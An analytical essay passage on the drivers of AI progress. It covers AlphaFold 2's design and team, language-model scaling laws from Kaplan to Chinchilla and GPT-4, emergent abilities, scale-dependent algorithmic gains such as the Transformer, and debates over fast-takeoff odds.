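Jumper and colleagues removed components from AlphaFold 2 and concluded that many mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. One result surprised AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper and discussed it in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). Much of the excitement before publication had been about a part of the structure module that processes three-dimensional positions. Removing this part made little difference as long as recycling stayed, but removing both caused a large drop in accuracy. AlQuraishi wrote that removing recycling alone also did little harm, but a reader commented that the paper's chart seemed to show a substantial loss. It is therefore safer to conclude only that each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

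The paper gives exact figures for a similar test on the sequence databases. Removing one large collection, which DeepMind had helped assemble from public sources, lowered the mean GDT by 0.4 points. Removing a public collection of microbial sequences lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses.

Removing one part of AlphaFold 2 at a time understates how much each part contributed, because some of its parts and data do overlapping jobs, whereas the same test exaggerated the contribution of each part of AlphaGo. Even so, no single trick seems to account for the jump. AlQuraishi thought the design contained enough new ideas for six or seven good papers, and was most impressed by how well they fitted together. The design looks more like the product of a large, coordinated team than of a lone insight, though the team had to invent many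 of the parts.

### Training compute

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training run used at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released the same year, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's own count, roughly forty times as much. DeepMind trained five final models, plus an earlier one to make the predicted structures. Even if each of the six used 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the total would be about a seventh of GPT-3's.

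The comparison shows that other large companies could have obtained the compute AlphaFold 2 needed. Compute may still have mattered, because the rivals were university groups, for whom 128 cores for several weeks was a lot. The figures also leave out failed experiments, and AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's ability to try many designs quickly had been essential in 2018.

Other evidence suggests that more compute alone would not have been enough. CASP reports no noticeable improvement in predicted contacts between 2018 and 2020, so the older line of work had stalled while AlphaFold 2 improved sharply. DeepMind also used about eight times as much compute as necessary on each prediction in the contest, by averaging over repeated runs, and later found that this hardly helped. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi concluded that the team's strength was software engineering good enough to make brute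 force unnecessary. For example, the team trained the network on fragments of a few hundred amino acids, yet it could predict the structures of proteins more than 2,000 amino acids long.

### A small team against hundreds of academics

In 2018 AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, were working on structure prediction. About ten people at DeepMind beat them all. He contrasted this with Go, where only a handful of people had worked on the problem. The number of people in a field is therefore a poor measure of how much effort the field can put into one system.

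Much of his explanation concerns how academics share results. Academic groups tended to keep their discoveries secret until the next CASP, so they learned from each other only once every two years, while colleagues at DeepMind could share results all the time. University laboratories also had almost no well-paid software engineers. Their students and junior researchers left after a few years and needed papers that would build their own reputations, whereas DeepMind's summary of AlphaFold 2 for the 2020 contest listed 18 joint first authors.

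AlQuraishi is well informed, but he was also a competitor explaining a defeat, and nobody has tried giving an academic consortium DeepMind's staff and structure. He ranks the particular people as the most important factor, and doubts that another team at DeepMind would have done as well. In 2018 he warned that the benefit of DeepMind's engineering might not be repeated, because a company like it joins a field for the first time only once. But the second advance was much larger than the first, so the arrival of better engineers can't be the whole explanation.

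The drug companies' behaviour is harder to explain, because they had far more money than the universities and a more obvious interest in proteins than Google, yet AlQuraishi says they spent virtually nothing on the problem. This supports Yudkowsky's view that rich companies can neglect an important line of research close to their own business. However, AlQuraishi accepts that better predictions had no immediate commercial use and would not greatly change drug development, because most of its cost comes at later stages. Christiano expects heavy investment where the payoff is obvious, and the payoff from better structure predictions was not obvious.

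### Public data and fast imitation

DeepMind could not have built AlphaFold 2 in 2000, however well it organised its staff. The system learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring and depositing in a public database. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also credits the gradual development of statistical methods for using evolutionary data. Cheap DNA sequencing had supplied that data, and researchers working on language had developed the attention mechanism that the Evoformer adapts. AlphaFold 2 therefore drew on an overhang of data and ideas, and DeepMind's contribution was to use them several years before anyone else would have.

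AlQuraishi first told a friend that academics would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2, but his friend thought two. After reading the paper, he settled on at least five or six years.

But once academics had seen the result, they needed much less time to come close to it. DeepMind's presentation at the end of 2020 gave so little detail that AlQuraishi complained publicly. David Baker's group at the University of Washington nevertheless worked from the general ideas and released RoseTTAFold in mid-2021, before DeepMind's paper came out. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but far better than earlier academic systems. OpenFold, a project AlQuraishi helped lead, later retrained the published design from scratch and closely matched the original's accuracy.

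Researchers produced a good imitation about seven months after a vague talk, which suggests that much of the five or six years would have been spent finding out which approach worked. Closing the remaining gap in accuracy took longer and required the full description, as one would expect if careful engineering supplied the last part.

Progress on single proteins then levelled off, but *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* attributes this to predictions approaching the limits of experimental accuracy. There was more room to improve on complexes of several proteins, and the main score for contacts between proteins almost doubled at the 2022 contest as other groups extended the new methods.

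### Where several large companies compete

AlphaFold is good evidence that a concentrated team can move a field several years ahead of its trend with modest compute. It is weaker evidence that one AI company could get that far ahead of another. The advantages AlQuraishi describes, such as permanent staff, professional engineers and a shared goal, set DeepMind apart from universities, but every leading AI company has them. If a field's progress is slow because nobody has organised it well, the first company to do so jumps ahead, but equally organised rivals can't repeat that jump.

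The problem also suited a company unusually well because it had a single agreed score, a regular contest and a large public dataset. AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind's way of working is excellent for answering such questions but much less useful for deciding which questions to ask. Some parts of AI research, such as making a model cheaper to train, have similarly clear measures of success, so a focused team could make rapid progress on them even in a crowded field.

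How long such a team would stay ahead depends partly on what its rivals learn. Baker's group began work on RoseTTAFold after DeepMind had shown in a public contest that the problem was solvable and outlined its method. A company that kept a new method secret and used it only internally would give its rivals neither the demonstration nor the outline.

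## Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4

While DeepMind was working on proteins with modest compute, OpenAI made rapid progress in language by using far more. Its models GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) learned in much the same way, but each used much more compute than the one before. They are the strongest case for smooth scaling, because OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

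### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so better predictions mean a lower average loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss falls as models grow. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained Transformers, a type of neural network that had overtaken older designs, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss followed three power laws:

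L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095, L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants, and each law applies when the other factors don't limit the model. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape hardly mattered, as a scaling account would predict. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

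"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also predicted that its own laws would break down. Beyond about 10¹² parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. Google's PaLM passed that compute estimate in 2022, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though the limit had seemed remote in 2020.

The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues expected the best use of extra compute to need little extra data. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They proposed a single formula:

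L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Compute is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

Later work has corrected both papers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement to two choices in the 2020 study, which used small models and left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Making the same two choices with the 2022 formula roughly reproduces the 2020 recommendation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the 2022 formula itself. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the dots in a published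 chart, and the formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded an important exponent. The corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

DeepMind had tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000 for Gopher. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.057.

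This small difference in loss came with a large difference in ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

Chinchilla is hard to explain by scaling alone, because it improved on Gopher without extra compute. By the corrected formula, a developer scaling up Gopher to match Chinchilla would have needed about three times the compute if it followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice, and nearly eight times if it kept to 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, three- to sixfold a year, those savings equal between seven months and two years of improvement. Several companies had been training very large models on about 300 billion tokens, so an improvement that needed no new invention went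 unused for two years in a field that was already spending heavily. This is a modest counterexample to Christiano's claim that developers of the best systems have already made the easy improvements.

### The prediction of GPT-4

OpenAI used a simpler law for GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of its partial results. The prediction was very accurate when compared with GPT-4's measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the model had not trained on.

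OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

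Extrapolation failed in a different way on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise when, by luck, a good bet lost or a bad one won. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so extending their results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These forecasts are good evidence that loss is predictable over a factor of 10,000 in compute when the method stays the same. They are much weaker evidence about sudden new abilities, because OpenAI could estimate pass rates only on problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least occasionally. This excludes any ability that the small models lacked completely. The loss also did not show which exams GPT-4 would do well in. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5. In competitive programming,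 GPT-4 was rated 392 and GPT-3.5 was rated 260, both below the 5th percentile.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected apparent examples. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a clear case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

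Another case shows how easily people can think a model needs new ideas when it only needs more scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM, which was the same kind of model as GPT-3, later succeeded with about eight times as much compute.

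In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens in a row, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about p^L. The same arithmetic applies to a task with 50 steps in which any mistake is fatal:

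| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

Errors per step have fallen tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the success rate has risen more than a hundredfold. At the 10% error rate, a test with 100 such tasks would more likely than not record no successes, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly as errors fell. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them.

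Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, improvement with model size looked smooth. When they kept the exact-match rule but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

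Their more lenient score also has a problem, as Berti and colleagues point out. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724. A smooth score can help with forecasting even if it is a poor measure of whether an answer is useful.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that they began to improve on MMLU only once their loss fell below a certain level. The paper found the same pattern when it measured the probability of the correct answer, which gives partial credit.

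Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained hundreds of small networks to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that learned to handle longer sums than the ones in training and those that did not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. The researchers saw the same split when they partly reset a small language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others never did, while a model three times as large learned it every time. The split remained when the researchers scored the models by their loss.

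On this account, a jump can be real in each model even though its probability changes smoothly. A company trains its largest model only once, so luck may help decide which generation first shows a given ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness during training, with sharp gains when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for a task. But its models had at most 410 million parameters, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times to check whether the same holds at that scale.

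Averages over many models look much smoother. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of more than 5,000 results from public models on twelve benchmarks, which found no sharp transitions. But pooling models with different designs and training would blur any threshold that each crossed at a different size, which weakens this evidence. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

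The scoring argument supports Christiano's view of takeoff less than it first seems to. People who track accuracy per step may be able to see a leap coming. But an employer who needs all 50 steps done correctly gets almost nothing from a model that is 90% accurate on each step and a great deal from one that is 99% accurate, so the leap in usefulness is real whichever score researchers use.

### Who paid for the curve

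Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-2 at roughly $50,000 and GPT-3 at around $5 million, at cloud prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. These figures are rough and don't all count the same things, but they imply that the cost rose about 2,000-fold in four years.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the qualitative change many people felt. Christiano replied that one should expect a lot of progress from spending a hundred times more. The corrected formula supports him, because under it a hundredfold increase in compute, divided well between parameters and data, removes about 56% of the loss that training can remove.

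GPT-3 was therefore about as capable as its cost would predict, but it arrived early. At the long-run growth rate of about fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase in compute takes almost three years, and OpenAI managed it in about 15 months. It could do so because GPT-2 had been cheap. DeepMind had already used far more compute on AlphaGo Zero than OpenAI used on GPT-2, so OpenAI was partly catching up with what a well-funded laboratory could afford.

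Yudkowsky points out that a company's board decides which system gets the big budget. If OpenAI's board had approved a GPT-4-sized budget in 2020, the same scaling law might have held while everyone else saw an enormous jump in capability. The actual history fits Christiano's view better, since each expensive model followed a cheaper one that had already worked. But a single company chose how much to increase spending at each step, first about a hundredfold and then about twentyfold.

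The scaling laws probably made those decisions easier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to the 2020 finding that model size should grow faster than data. A curve that has held over several orders of magnitude is a strong argument for investment, because it makes the result of spending on a new model more predictable. In that sense, the laws helped bring about the spending that kept progress on the curve. Other companies adopted their error about data along with their useful findings.

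### The engineering behind a predictable run

Making large runs follow the curve also took a great deal of work. OpenAI says that a large focus of the GPT-4 project was building infrastructure and training methods that behave predictably at every size. It couldn't test many settings at full scale, so it needed methods that would behave in the big run as they had in small ones. The accurate forecast is therefore evidence of good engineering as well as of a regularity in machine learning.

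Runs can easily end up above the curve. Developers normally follow a schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run made the final model noticeably worse. In DeepMind's data, Besiroglu and colleagues noticed a few models with losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar compute. These models were trained on very few tokens for their size, but it is unclear why they did so badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five worst out of their main fit.

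There were good reasons to leave them out, but the omission means that the law describes what competent training achieves. A less skilled team with the same chips could get a much worse model. The success of scaling is therefore weaker evidence against engineering as a cause, because the smooth curve shows what more compute does once skilled engineers have removed the other obstacles.

### Returns to further pretraining

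By 2025 many people thought that the gains from scaling up pretraining were shrinking. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the two models with the largest known pretraining runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. Journalists attributed this to a shortage of good text, though the returns to more text of the same quality may also have been low.

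Neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3 was a clean test of scaling. GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, had probably been less effective. Grok 3 seemed too small for its compute, probably because xAI wanted it to be cheap to run, and xAI's methods were probably somewhat weaker than the leading laboratories'. Redwood Research was more confident that extra compute was bringing better returns in reinforcement learning, and that companies were shifting their effort to it.

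The scaling laws also roughly predict disappointing gains. Under the corrected formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 0.053, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.035. Each step removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss and takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A company could decide that the improvement isn't worth the money even if the law held exactly.

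Researchers need accurate predictions far beyond their data to tell whether a scaling law has broken down or has only become expensive to follow, and they are still revising the formula. The version in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas. Its error was about a sixth of the 2022 formula's in one test of distant extrapolation, but barely lower in another. When a large model performs worse than an older formula predicted, the reason may therefore only be that the formula was slightly wrong.

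The continued growth of training compute in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because a company can increase its total budget while spending a smaller share on pretraining. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that a new model trained with the latest methods but only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than the best models at the time. If so, most of the progress in the two years after GPT-4 came from better methods, even though the strongest evidence for the importance of compute came from the years before it.

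## The Transformer and methods that pay off only at scale

When Ho and colleagues divided progress between compute and methods, they assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. The best case for checking this is the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. If the Transformer's advantage grew as companies bought more chips, then some of the apparently steady progress in methods was due to the growth of compute.

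### LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time. It carries forward a fixed-size memory, and at each token it computes how much of the old memory to erase and what to add. A name from 500 tokens ago helps only if it is still in memory after 500 of these updates. Training is also slow on parallel hardware, because the network can't process a token until it has finished the previous one.

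Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The current token produces a query vector q, and each earlier token j has a key vector kⱼ. The network gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector and q·kⱼ is large when the query and key match. It then uses these weights to average the information held at the earlier tokens. Attention can reach a name 500 tokens back in one step, and during training the network can process a whole passage at once.

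Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

### The MIT experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to explain an earlier estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The central estimate implies a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold over the period.

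The MIT team found far smaller savings in small models. Most of the individual improvements they tested saved less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both, subtracted 1.9 from each loss as the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly with compute, so it needed an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss. The figures differ somewhat between the paper's two versions.

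| Saving in compute relative to an LSTM | First version (2025) | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Transformer, extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017 | 91× | 77× |
| All methods together, extrapolated to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |

A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), puts the saving at about 6× at that scale and 28× at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which agrees with the first two rows.

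A power law explains why the gap widens. Suppose the removable loss is a/T^α for the Transformer and b/T^β for the LSTM, where T is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with T, the LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(α/β), so its disadvantage grows as T^(α/β − 1). A line through 6.28× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28× at 10¹⁷ FLOP gives α/β − 1 ≈ 0.325, which means that each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

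The Transformer itself is scale-dependent, but most later refinements are scale-independent, meaning that they save about the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the run. When Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with a "retro" one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, the two scaling curves had nearly the same slope.

The Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data also helps only at large scale. According to Forethought, the old and new advice are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the new advice gives a tenfold or greater improvement at the frontier. This partly excuses the companies that followed the wrong advice for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests that they found the mistake fairly soon after it became expensive, and that finding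 it required a series of large training runs.

### Doubling times of seven and thirteen months

In the first version of the paper, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold at the frontier. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and Chinchilla a factor of nearly 10, which together make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain amounts to about 14.4 doublings in 96 months, or one every 6.7 months, close to the 2024 estimate of eight months.

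Forethought repeats the calculation for a developer that never trains with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain is then only about 155-fold, or 2^7.3, which gives a doubling time of 13 months. This fits the experiments well, because the power law above gives the Transformer a 59× advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper attributes another 2.6× to scale-independent methods, for a total of 154×. One sentence in the first version puts progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at just 20×, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× gap measured in smaller runs.

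Nearly all of the 155× comes from the Transformer, so neither doubling time describes a steady stream of discoveries. Without the Transformer, the remaining 2.6× amounts to one doubling in almost six years. The seven-month figure is also shorter because its period starts in 2017, just before the Transformer's gain. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the first version's total gives a doubling time of about ten months.

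The Transformer looks like a jump in algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the Transformer's extrapolated 77-fold saving in 2017 equals about four years of progress from a single design. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights are very large. But the full gain came only with large training runs, which developers had to pay for.

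### Two ways of combining methods and compute

The usual model of effective compute is C = A·T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. A method that doubles A therefore doubles effective compute for both a student and Google. The opposite extreme is C = min(A, T), where A is now the largest training run that the methods can use well. Suppose an old method works well up to 10²⁰ FLOP and a new one up to 10²⁴. Someone with 10¹⁸ FLOP gains nothing by switching, while a company with 10²³ FLOP increases its effective compute by a factor of 1,000. The Transformer lies between these extremes, because it was already six to eight times better in the smallest tests.

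The product formula goes wrong because analysts can't observe A directly. They estimate it by working out how much compute an old method would have needed to match the new model, then dividing by the compute the new model used. If a company switched to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only bought more chips, with its compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.2^0.325, or about 1.6, each year. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would report 60% annual progress in algorithms, even though the company's engineers had invented nothing. Gundlach and colleagues get 63% for modern models measured this way, and 0% when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

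The division of credit between a new method and added compute even depends on the order of events. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP to a Transformer at 10²¹, and the power law holds that far. If the developer switches design first, the new method contributes a factor of 28, which is 21% of the total advance in logarithms. If it scales up the LSTM first and then switches, the method contributes a factor of about 560, or 41%. The difference, a factor of 20, depends on both the new design and the extra compute, so no method of accounting can assign it to one of them.

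Engineers can also get too little credit. Large clusters waste more time on communication between chips, and keeping the chips busy takes constant work. According to figures collected by a reader of Byrnes's article, training achieved 30% of peak speed on a single chip in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 chips for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38–43% on 16,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Because the share hardly changed after 2022, this work doesn't appear in A. An analyst would record only that T went up, even though T would have grown much more slowly without the work.

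### How much weight the experiments can bear

The MIT models were tiny, so the curves have to be extended by five orders of magnitude, from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to the 1.3 × 10²² that the paper's first version uses for 2023. Lowering the exponent from 0.325 to 0.25 would cut the Transformer's advantage at that scale by more than half. The paper's revised version halved the total for 2023.

The experiments could overstate or understate the gap between Transformers and LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers, and few have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably helps the LSTM, because its main weakness is using information from much further back.

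The distinction between the two kinds of method is also less firm than the paper suggests. It counts mixture-of-experts, in which each token uses only part of a network, as a fixed gain of 2×. Forethought cites later studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rose with compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for economising on compute, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, when Meta had used 30.8 million on faster chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods, including mixture-of-experts, work best at scale, so even DeepSeek needed a lot of compute to benefit from them.

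The paper is also limited to pretraining loss and to methods up to 2023. Training that rewards correct answers probably works badly below a certain scale, because a model that never succeeds gives it nothing to reinforce, but Forethought found no study that measures this cleanly. MIRI estimates that, with such training included, the compute needed for a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year in 2023–2025. Critics replied that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive that result. Without them, the rate might be close to the older estimates.

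Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that progress at a fixed level of ability has been faster than the MIT accounting implies. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this 600-fold fall, better learning algorithms for 5×, software optimisation for 2.5× and better data for 8×. The last three multiply to 100×, or a doubling roughly every 13 months, all of it after the Transformer arrived. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithms with a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. Both estimates are rough, but they are far above 2.6×. Much of the difference may come from data and optimisation, which the MIT experiments didn't test.

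The hardest limitation to address is that nobody has observed AI research with compute held fixed. Researchers knew that next year's runs would be larger, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well in large runs and to drop those that helped only in small ones. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same people would have searched for different methods and might have found them. The 155-fold gain at that scale may therefore understate what they could have achieved, because they were mostly looking for methods that would work at larger scales.

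### Higher or lower odds of a fast takeoff

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise or lower the odds of a fast takeoff. The argument for lower odds applies to a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI improves AI on a fixed stock of chips. If past progress at fixed compute was about half as fast as people had thought, the best guess for the speed of such a takeoff should be lower too.

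The case for higher odds is that each increase in compute makes new methods worth finding. AI researchers working with runs of 10³² FLOP might discover many methods that do nothing useful at 10²⁷, and past rates of discovery would be a poor guide to how many there are. Forethought adds an analogy with organisations, where there is more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. The argument for lower odds seems stronger at present because it is at least based on measurements, while the case for higher odds is mostly that those measurements may not apply.

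More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought reckons that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. In that sense, scaling can substitute for talent. For small teams, however, a method that will be very valuable at scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in any experiment they can afford. They may still invent the method, as a small group at Google did with the Transformer, but they need someone with a large budget to show its value.

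### Byrnes's case for a new design

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the most important advance to need hardly any compute. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever companies add to them, and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards the cortex as a single general learning method that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and the same brain went from life on the savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets without any redesign.

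Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and that companies are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. Once someone finds it, he expects one gaming GPU to be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work, he says, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*.

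This would be a hard takeoff without any recursive self-improvement. It would also start with a huge hardware overhang, because the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs. Byrnes thinks this kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have built them years before. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, to show that a $1 million prize doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Another objection is that language models will discover the new design as part of a gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes expects them to be no more important in finding it than ordinary research tools such as Google. He wouldn't mind much if he were wrong about that, since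 his concern is how fast AI advances after the discovery.

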